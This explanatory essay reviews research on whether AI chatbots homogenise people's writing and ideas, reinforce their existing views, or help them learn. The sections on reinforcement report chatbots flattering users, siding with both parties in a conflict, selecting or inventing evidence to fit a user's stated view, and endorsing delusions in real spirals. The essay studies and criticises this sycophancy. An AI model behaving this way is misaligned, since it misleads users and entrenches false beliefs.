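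### Whose norms the models reflect

Sourati and colleagues add that models pull people towards the views and style of a particular group. English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated people in Western countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training data, and models tend to reproduce their views and style as if these were the standard for clear, intelligent writing. In the questionnaire studies, GPT-3.5's answers were closest to those of people in such countries.

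More recently, Wright and colleagues found a similar lean in factual answers. They compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. They asked all their questions in English, though, so this doesn't show what someone asking in another language would get.

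If models do pull people towards these norms, an American graduate might hardly change, while people elsewhere would have to change a lot.

### Ways to get more varied answers

Developers can reverse some of the narrowing. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a tuning method with separate controls for variety and for closeness to the earlier model. Other methods keep rare but good answers, or reward novelty directly, according to the overview in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

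Users can get more variety by changing what they ask. In *verbalised sampling*, they request several answers with their probabilities and then pick one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, the distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, about two-fifths of the way to the human level. Raising a model's randomness setting adds less variety. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), a set of human reviews contained 85,334 different words, while reviews by a Llama 2 model contained 18,900 at the least random setting and 33,908 at the most random.

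Sourati and colleagues doubt that such methods restore the variety they care about, because a model can produce five different jokes about coffee without any of them reflecting how someone from a particular place or background would see it. They also warn that pushing a model too far from its training data may make it invent more facts.

### From similar models to similar people

Similar models don't necessarily make their users more alike. In the experiments above, every model got the same request, but people normally write their own. People who ask for a wedding speech, for example, describe different couples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that differences in originality depend more on the prompt than on the model, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the user's contribution. However, requests probably have to differ substantially to produce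 different responses, since Jiang and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated whole phrases when the same request was worded differently.

For AI to make people more alike, they also have to keep what it suggests. Sourati and colleagues say that users often settle for a suggestion that seems good enough, and they cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted towards its opinion. But people may mostly be keeping the model's style. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. That loss of variety matters for hearing individual voices or diagnosing illness from a person's writing, but much less for Mill's concern about conformity.

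The effect also depends on how many people use AI. As the formula from Nguyen and colleagues showed, partial use can even make a group more varied. Sourati expects the influence to spread beyond users. He says in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same, because it would seem more credible or socially acceptable. This pressure combines informational and normative influence, and he could feel it without using a chatbot. This is plausible, although Asch's results suggest that such pressure is much weaker when the group isn't unanimous.

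The claim that AI makes people think more alike, and not just write more alike, also depends on its effects lasting. Sourati and colleagues list this as an open question because no one has yet followed users long enough to see whether their memory and ways of reasoning change, or whether such changes are reversible.

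## The case that AI confirms each person's existing views

Chatbots adapt to the person asking, and one of the most common ways is by agreeing with them. Suppose two flatmates disagree about rent control, and each tells the same chatbot their opinion and asks what it thinks. If it agrees with both, each may become more certain, which would move them further apart. On the reinforcement view, people can therefore all use the same few models without becoming more alike.

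Ordinary chatbots sometimes agree with both sides of a personal conflict. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides. With no special instructions, it told both narrators that they weren't in the wrong in 24.6% of the pairs. On three sets of two-option questions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

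In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots reinforce beliefs differently from social media. A social media feed mostly influences its reader, whereas in a chat the user's messages also shape the answers, turn by turn, and the answers then shape the user's beliefs. Asch's subjects made far fewer errors once one other person broke with the group, but a private chat has no such person unless the chatbot disagrees. Au Yeung and colleagues are writing about delusions, and they stress that the evidence there consists mostly of media reports and individual cases. Their argument could apply to ordinary opinions too, probably with much milder effects.

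### Why training rewards agreement

If raters like agreement, preference tuning will make a model agree more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference tuning.) They compared replies that endorse a user's false belief with replies that correct it. Light tuning makes endorsement more common if the endorsing replies have the higher average score, and less common if the correcting replies do.

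The size of the change depends on how the model behaved before. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the endorsing reply. By the tuning formula for answers A and B, light tuning multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5 and strong tuning by about 58:

| Endorsement before tuning | After light tuning | After strong tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 2% | 3% | 54% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that tuning has almost no effect if the untuned model is confident enough to ignore the user's view. In this example, the 2% endorsement rate is low enough that light tuning barely changes it, but strong tuning still does. Strong tuning also depends more on the highest scores than on the average, so a few endorsing replies with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if correcting replies score better on average. In their experiments, such differences in score were common and shifted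 the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

Ratings can come from ordinary users as well as paid raters. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

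### Memory and user profiles

A model can only agree with a view it can detect, and chat memory gives it more evidence of the user's views. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They counted the replies that didn't suggest the narrator had done anything wrong.

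Without any background on the user, the models cleared the narrator of blame in 30% to 73% of replies. Adding a short profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The raw chat history had a much smaller effect than the profile on the first three models. Because the profile came with an instruction to personalise, this suggests that the instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Adding long conversations unrelated to the user also made three models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. Some of what looks like personalisation may therefore be an effect of long conversations in general.

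The results for politics were different. The students rated how well short explanations of policy issues matched their own views. On average, explanations the model wrote using their chat history matched no better than those it wrote without it. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain warns in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that people who talk to a model for a long time and begin to outsource their thinking to it may end up in an echo chamber.

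AI can also agree with users more in tone than in substance. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared nine models' answers with and without invented user profiles, using another model as the judge. When the models gave personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but it was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, so the models sounded kinder while challenging the user more. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. In longer debates, one model gave up its position more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience, though having the opponent's profile alone made no significant difference.

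Kelley and Riedl propose that models imitate two kinds of human relationship, one with an adviser who diagnoses and one with a peer who accommodates, and they connect these with Deutsch and Gerard's informational and normative influence. They didn't test that explanation directly. Their results also conflict with those of Jain and colleagues on one point. In stories from the same Reddit forum, their profiles didn't change how much blame the models assigned to the narrator, perhaps because Kelley and Riedl left the models to decide what to do with the profile, whereas Jain and colleagues told theirs to personalise.

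### How agreement can mislead a rational person

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a perfectly rational person can be misled by an assistant that confirms her existing views, if she misunderstands how it chooses what to tell her.

Their example comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Suppose the true rule is "any three rising numbers", but the user suspects "three rising even numbers" and gives each rule a probability of 0.50. She tells the assistant her guess and asks for another example. A sycophantic assistant picks one that fits her guess, such as 8, 10, 12.

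About an eighth of all rising triples consist only of even numbers (½ × ½ × ½). If the user thinks that the assistant picked its example at random from those that obey the true rule, an all-even triple is eight times as likely under her rule as under the broader one. Each such example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of her rule by 8:

- Before any example, the odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50.
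- After one example, they are 8 to 1, or 0.89.
- After two, they are 64 to 1, or 0.98.

Everything the assistant has told her is true, since 8, 10, 12 does obey the rule, and her arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake is treating examples chosen to fit her guess as a random sample. A randomly chosen example would include an odd number seven times out of eight, which would refute her guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such an assistant does not change the average belief of a population of users. Suppose everyone gives the two rules equal probability, and half of them tell the assistant the narrow rule while half tell it the broad one. After one example, the first half give the narrow rule a probability of 0.89. The second half get random rising triples, which refute the narrow rule seven times out of eight, so the probability they give it falls to 0.11 on average. The overall average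 is still 0.50, but two groups that started with the same belief now differ by 0.78. If the assistant had ignored everyone's guesses, the average in both halves would have fallen to 0.11.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people, who each had three rounds with an assistant based on GPT-5.1. In each round, participants saw three numbers, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, so the typical mistake was to guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two.

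| How the assistant chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The most important comparison is between the first and last rows. People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, and became slightly more confident. Most people who saw random examples didn't find the rule either, but they lost a lot of confidence in their wrong guesses, which also brought them closer to the truth.

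The difference in discovery rates between people shown examples that fitted their guess and people shown examples that contradicted it could easily be due to chance. In a fifth group, where the assistant had instructions to validate people enthusiastically but none about choosing examples, 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than in the group with the ordinary chatbot, which is consistent with the idea that the choice of examples hinders discovery more than praise does.

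The similar results in the last two rows also don't prove that the ordinary chatbot was trying to please users. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for verification, or continued a pattern in the conversation. The task was abstract, had nothing at stake and took about five minutes, so it provides little evidence about how people handle beliefs they care about.

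### Spirals of belief

In a longer conversation, a user's growing confidence can affect what she says next, and therefore how the chatbot replies. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and ask whether sycophancy alone could cause a delusional spiral like his in someone who reasons perfectly.

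In their simulation, a user begins undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then reports a piece of evidence. Sometimes it picks the evidence at random, and otherwise it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary. She believes it always reports honestly. Each report shifts her odds by a factor of only 1.5, but she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once reports for it outnumber reports against it by twelve.

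With an honest chatbot, this hardly ever happened within 100 rounds. It happened significantly more often when just a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when all of them were. A chatbot that made up evidence without regard to the user's opinion misled fewer people, so the agreement itself added to the harm. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention.

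Other researchers have extended this model. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a version by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) finds a threshold of sycophancy above which the user's initial view grows stronger and belief can settle into either of two opposite states. These results show that spirals are possible under the models' assumptions, but not how often they occur.

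The best data on real spirals come from people who believe chatbots harmed them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 such people's conversations with chatbots. A language model classed 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. Users had a strong but brief effect on what chatbots said, and chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users.

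The largest accumulated influence, though, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. So these chatbots were probably both echoing their users and continuing a story they had helped create. Flattery was also common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

Mehta and colleagues showed only that one kind of message tended to precede another, not that one caused the other. Their participants came forward because something had gone badly wrong, so we can't infer from the results what happens to a typical user.

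### Whether people want agreement

If people prefer assistants that agree with them, companies have a commercial reason to offer such assistants. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as taxes on the rich with an assistant based on GPT-5. They randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against.

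People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The correlations between people's opinions and their ratings were modest. For trust, they were 0.29 with the assistant that argued for a proposal and −0.24 with the one that argued against it, so opinion accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in trust. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's had no such benefit, and introverts trusted an introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

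People found assistants that agreed with them more persuasive, but their opinions moved more towards the assistant's position when it disagreed. Some of this movement is probably regression to the mean, which here would look like persuasion by a disagreeing assistant, and there was no group without AI to show how much. Even so, if people like agreement but learn more from disagreement, that is a problem for the reinforcement view, because the outcome then depends on which kind of assistant they use.

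Naveed and Fain's experiments suggest that people want agreement from AI only up to a point. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary one, an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, and two made more sycophantic to different degrees. On average, people rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful, although it was instructed to stay respectful. But the two extra-sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. A company could therefore lose approval by making its assistant blunter without gaining any by making it more flattering.

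The effects on opinion were small. People changed their rating of the policy in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the ordinary one, though the statistical evidence for this difference is borderline. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the four versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably. It is unclear whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone, because the instructions changed both. All these ratings followed short conversations, so they don't show which assistant people would keep using for a year.

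### What the argument assumes about users

The argument assumes that users don't discount the assistant's agreement. In the number puzzle, a user who knew that the assistant always chose examples to fit her guess would keep her belief at 0.50 after seeing 8, 10, 12, because she would have seen an all-even triple whichever rule was true. People often discount a human flatterer's agreement in this way, and some discount a chatbot's once they notice what it is doing.

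It is harder for users to discount a chatbot's replies when it is sycophantic only some of the time. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often. These users became falsely certain much less often than unsuspecting ones, but still more often than with an honest chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that told only selected truths was harder for them to detect than one that made things up, and it misled them more. Real people may do worse than these simulated users. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but kept using it, and some people in other studies noticed the sycophancy and welcomed it.

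The argument also holds only if people already have a view, or at least show which way they lean. Somebody who asks neutrally about a new law gives the chatbot nothing to agree with, unless it can guess their view from earlier conversations. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the models often declined to guess a student's politics. If preferences form while people are choosing, as Slovic argued, many users will have no view for the chatbot to confirm, and its first answer may supply one. If it gives everyone much the same answer, their views will become more alike.

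Undecided users can also start to lean one way by chance and then lean further, as Chandra found, but this took many rounds on a single question. Reinforcement is therefore most likely in long conversations about politics, personal conflicts and cherished theories, where people tend to state their position early. Even there, a chatbot usually gives information as well as agreement. Researchers can tell which has more effect by using Conlon and Schwardmann's measure of the gap between opposing sides.

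## The case that convergence is learning, or will correct itself

People can also come to agree because they have learned the same thing. Suppose one neighbour thinks there is an 80% chance that a new vaccine is safe and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a good encyclopedia article, whose evidence is ten times as likely to be found if the vaccine is safe as if it isn't. The first neighbour's odds rise from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, and the second's from 1 to 4 to 2.5 to 1, so their probabilities become 98% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 26 without any social pressure.

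On the learning view, much of the convergence that AI causes comes from people moving towards better-supported beliefs, and it may reduce polarisation. A related view is that convergence will correct itself, because people want to be distinct and start to avoid whatever marks a text as machine-made. The first view needs evidence that the beliefs people move towards are better supported, and the second needs evidence that variety returns after it has fallen.

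### AI-drafted statements in group deliberation

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) used experiments with 5,734 participants to test whether AI could help people who disagree about politics find common ground. The system it tested, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

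Participants worked in groups of about five. Each privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The software then counted the predicted rankings as votes to pick the winners. The members ranked the winning statements themselves and privately criticised the top one, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

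In 75 groups, a randomly chosen participant also wrote statements and received a bonus for each one the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than a professional.

The change in people's own opinions matters more here. Tessler and colleagues measured *group agreement*, the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise of about eight points is roughly equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Regression to the mean or hearing the other side would have affected them too, so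 the statements probably caused the rise.

It is less clear that AI was essential, or that people were learning facts. Agreement also seemed to rise when the human mediator's statement won. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and it works from what the members wrote. Participants may have learned what their opponents cared about, or what a reasonable compromise looks like. They may also have conformed, since they could see from each statement what "the group" thought. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and minorities in 20% to 26%, even though the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

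In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions in separate groups. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. When separate groups move in the same direction, good arguments may have persuaded them all, or the AI system may be slanted. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how many of its members moved that way. But this test compares groups, so it could miss a slant that affected all of them equally.

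The designers also decide what counts as common ground. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that an earlier version could maximise the approval of the whole group or consider only its most dissatisfied member. They hope AI can ease a trade-off described by the political scientist James Fishkin, who thinks it is hard to include many people, treat them equally and have them deliberate carefully at the same time.

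Some critics doubt that deliberation should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think it should. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and that members may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Getting people to take part is also a problem. In a survey of 1,850 Germans cited in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

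### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The evidence for learning is stronger when a belief is known to be false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by 20% on average and was still that low at least two months later, Nieman Lab reports. Belief changes based on evidence may therefore last longer than the preference shifts that Simon and colleagues studied. Participants also became less confident in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

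Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience. Calling the chatbot an expert instead of an AI made no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the facts persuaded people. Every group had a debunking conversation, and the study included only people who were at least 50% confident at the start, so regression to the mean could have exaggerated the drop.

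In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among people who debated it with a chatbot labelled as AI, and 12% of them went from believing it to doubting it. Confidence in the control group rose by 0.8 points. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that short conversations with AI also reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

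Some researchers expect chatbots to moderate political opinion partly because chatbots seem nonpartisan. Boissin and colleagues point out that most chatbots present themselves as neither Democrat nor Republican, and Ballot and colleagues cite earlier work in which partisan Republicans rated fact-checks as less biased when they were credited to AI. Ballot and colleagues therefore expected the AI label to help, but participants' confidence fell by about 13 points when they thought they were debating a person, nearly twice as much as with the AI label, even though the chatbot had the same instructions. Participants also rated the supposed AI as less neutral. The researchers suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, either in general or on matters of health. If this wariness grows, chatbots may also moderate political opinion less.

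In the experiments by Boissin and Ballot, researchers also told the chatbot to argue against the belief. An ordinary chatbot may not do so, and the one in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle mostly left people with their wrong guesses. Still, Conlon and Schwardmann found that even flattering advice can bring people's choices closer together.

### When agreement is not learning

If the encyclopedia article in the opening example had been wrong, the neighbours would have converged by the same amount. They would be 98% and 71% sure of something false, and neither could correct the other's mistake. Convergence therefore counts as learning only if people end up nearer the truth. Researchers can check that for the origin of a virus, but not for how many people should be in prison.

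A source can also mislead people by telling them only selected truths, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. A chatbot that can find the facts most damaging to a conspiracy theory can presumably also find the facts that make the theory look most plausible. Someone who consults such a source may feel well informed, and if millions of others consult it too, nobody they know will have heard the facts it left out.

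Even so, the learning view could still be right. Encyclopedias and newspapers also make mistakes and leave things out, and a person whose main alternative is a conspiracy forum is probably better off with a chatbot. But a smaller gap between opponents is not enough to show that AI has improved anyone's opinions.

### Whether culture resists sameness

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points out in a *Nature* feature of September 2026 that globalisation has reduced some large-scale kinds of variety, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures keep appearing. According to this argument, culture is resilient because people want to be distinctive, and they want it more when they fear that readers will think a machine wrote their words. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026) summarises the feature in Chinese. *Alberto Acerbi. Tecnopanico* (2026),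 a review of Acerbi's book about fears of digital media, describes his position as a cautious middle path between panic and optimism.

In the same *Nature* feature, Sourati and colleagues argue that earlier technologies mainly carried information, whereas generative AI shapes it. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to people's deference to AI. If that is right, variety won't recover unless people defer to AI less.

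In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and De Courson (2025) use a mathematical model to show that even weak individual preferences can determine where a culture settles, which is a reason for optimism. Suppose, for example, that 90% of people use a fashionable greeting but only 30% would choose it for themselves. In each round, 95% of people copy someone at random and 5% follow their own taste. Copying doesn't change the greeting's share on average, but the people who follow their own taste pull it down towards 30%, and it gets halfway there in about 14 rounds.

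AI could change this result. Suppose 5% of people follow their own taste, another 5% take a chatbot's suggestion, which is always the fashionable greeting, and the rest copy others. The share using that greeting then settles at 65%. Weak preferences can undo a passing fashion, but they only partly offset a steady influence of similar strength. If people form their preferences while choosing, as Slovic argued, the chatbot may also raise the share who prefer the fashionable greeting above 30%. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studies when reliance on AI could cause "cultural collapse", in which people vary and innovate less and culture accumulates more slowly.

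### The fall of "delve" and the rise of "rather than"

The best evidence that people avoid sounding like AI comes from scientific writing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "delve" became 1,360% more common in scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024, while "investigate" rose by only 8.9%. But *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in the abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv in the spring of 2024, soon after researchers had pointed them out as signs of AI writing. Other researchers attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o that May, but Geng and Trotta reply that it started too early for that.

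Less conspicuous changes continued, with "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, becoming more common and "is" and "are" becoming rarer. Authors may have edited out the notorious words or told the model to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four words, it used them less but didn't drop them entirely.

New habits have also appeared. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. Two experienced researchers, who didn't know which year each example came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones. But when authors revised their 2026 papers, they used the phrase slightly more. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that fixing one phrase would move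 the habit into another form. When GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, revised papers it had written, it used "rather than" less and the similar pattern "X, not Y" more.

Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, report a broader reversal. As a sign of AI-era style, they measured how much better Llama 3 predicted a text than an older model trained only on pre-2022 writing did. By mid-2023, this measure had risen by 23% in messages on the chat platform Discord and by 15% in computer science papers. It then fell by 18% and 12% from its peak, which would bring both almost back to where they started. Doshi and Li interpret the fall as deliberate avoidance of AI style. However, the version of Llama 3 they used was trained on data only up to early 2023, so later writing may have been harder to predict simply because it was about newer things.

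People don't always try hard to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited AI-written text to match their own style usually left in the words associated with AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that heavy users recognised that AI diminished their voice and creativity but were just as satisfied with the results.

Even if everyone learned to avoid the telltale words, their ideas could stay alike, because people who want to be distinct can't correct a sameness they don't notice. A reader can spot "delve" in a single essay, but would have to compare many essays to see that an idea is common. A student who rewrites a chatbot's three arguments against school uniforms in her own words may not know that half the class has used the same three.

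### Where the three views part

The homogenisation, reinforcement and learning views lead to different answers to six questions:

1. Do texts and ideas made with AI become more alike? If culture corrects itself, any loss of variety should shrink as people notice it, and it should affect ideas as well as wording.
2. Do people adopt the opinions that AI presents to them? The homogenisation view needs them to do so even when the AI gives no good reasons. On the learning view, evidence should matter most.
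3. Does advice from chatbots move people together or apart? Here the reinforcement view makes its clearest prediction, that people who began on opposite sides end up further apart.
4. Do personalised agents preserve people's tastes? An agent might choose what is popular, repeat what its user already likes, or help the user discover something new.
5. Do small effects grow through feedback between people and AI? Both worries become more serious if they do, whereas the self-correction view expects people to push back.
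6. When does a changed preference remain a person's own? People who agree about every measurement may still disagree about whether someone has learned, conformed or been manipulated.

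## Do texts and ideas made with AI become more alike?

Texts and ideas made with AI do become more alike on average, though far less than the models' own answers would suggest. In an early and much-cited experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in the UK write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

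Stories by writers who could get one idea from AI scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and might be developed into a publishable book. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done badly on an earlier creativity test. With five ideas, their stories scored about as well as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

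The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. The scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the rise was about a tenth of the range. Liu and Shu found the same result in most of their reanalyses.

### Why each writer gains and the group loses

Everyone who asked for an idea about the sea sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence request. Suppose it suggests a ghost ship to 30 writers out of 100, and only five of them would have thought of one themselves. The other 25 may well write better stories than they would have alone, and each story seems fresh to someone who reads only that one. The repetition is noticeable only to someone who reads many of the 100 stories. Doshi and Hauser's raters read six stories each, two per topic, so they had little chance to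 notice repetition or mark it down.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and the group ends up worse off. If one writer gives up the ghost ship idea, that writer loses the better rating, and readers still get the other twenty-nine ghost ship stories.

Ordinary use of AI may reduce variety less than the experiment suggests. Writers couldn't word their own requests or ask follow-up questions, and they earned nothing extra for standing out.

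### The combined evidence

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is the best summary of such experiments. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. It covers 19 studies, published between 2022 and early 2026, that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. These studies gave 61 effect sizes. Several often came from the same study, so the analysis used a model that allows for similarity among results from one study.

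The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of 0.334 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant, held up when the researchers varied their methods, and didn't seem to come from journals favouring positive results. With an effect this size, if you picked one person who used AI and one who didn't, the AI user's work would be the closer of the two to the work of others in their own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

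The models Wenger and Kenett studied differed from people by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations on the same kind of question. The measures aren't the same, but the contrast suggests that much of the similarity in models' answers doesn't carry over into the work people hand in.

The effect was largest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), this is probably because people looking for a specific solution rely more on the software's predictable suggestions. The two researchers told Dolan that the pattern resembles *fixation*, the well-known effect where seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything different. With AI, very many people see similar examples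 at about the same time.

In a few of the studies, people did new creative tasks after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. The pooled result for real-world work, such as essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, was also small but significant, and it is also based on few studies.

### Before and after ChatGPT

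*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest study of real-world writing, covering more than 880,000 texts. Most of them come from three collections that start in 2018: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv. For each month, the researchers calculated how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text.

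| Collection | Variety before ChatGPT | Sudden change at its release | Variety afterwards | Did AI use predict the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Already falling | None | Fell faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | Roughly level | None | Fell | Yes |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell slightly | No |

The last column comes from a Granger test, which checks whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helps predict variety in the current month, beyond what past variety predicts.

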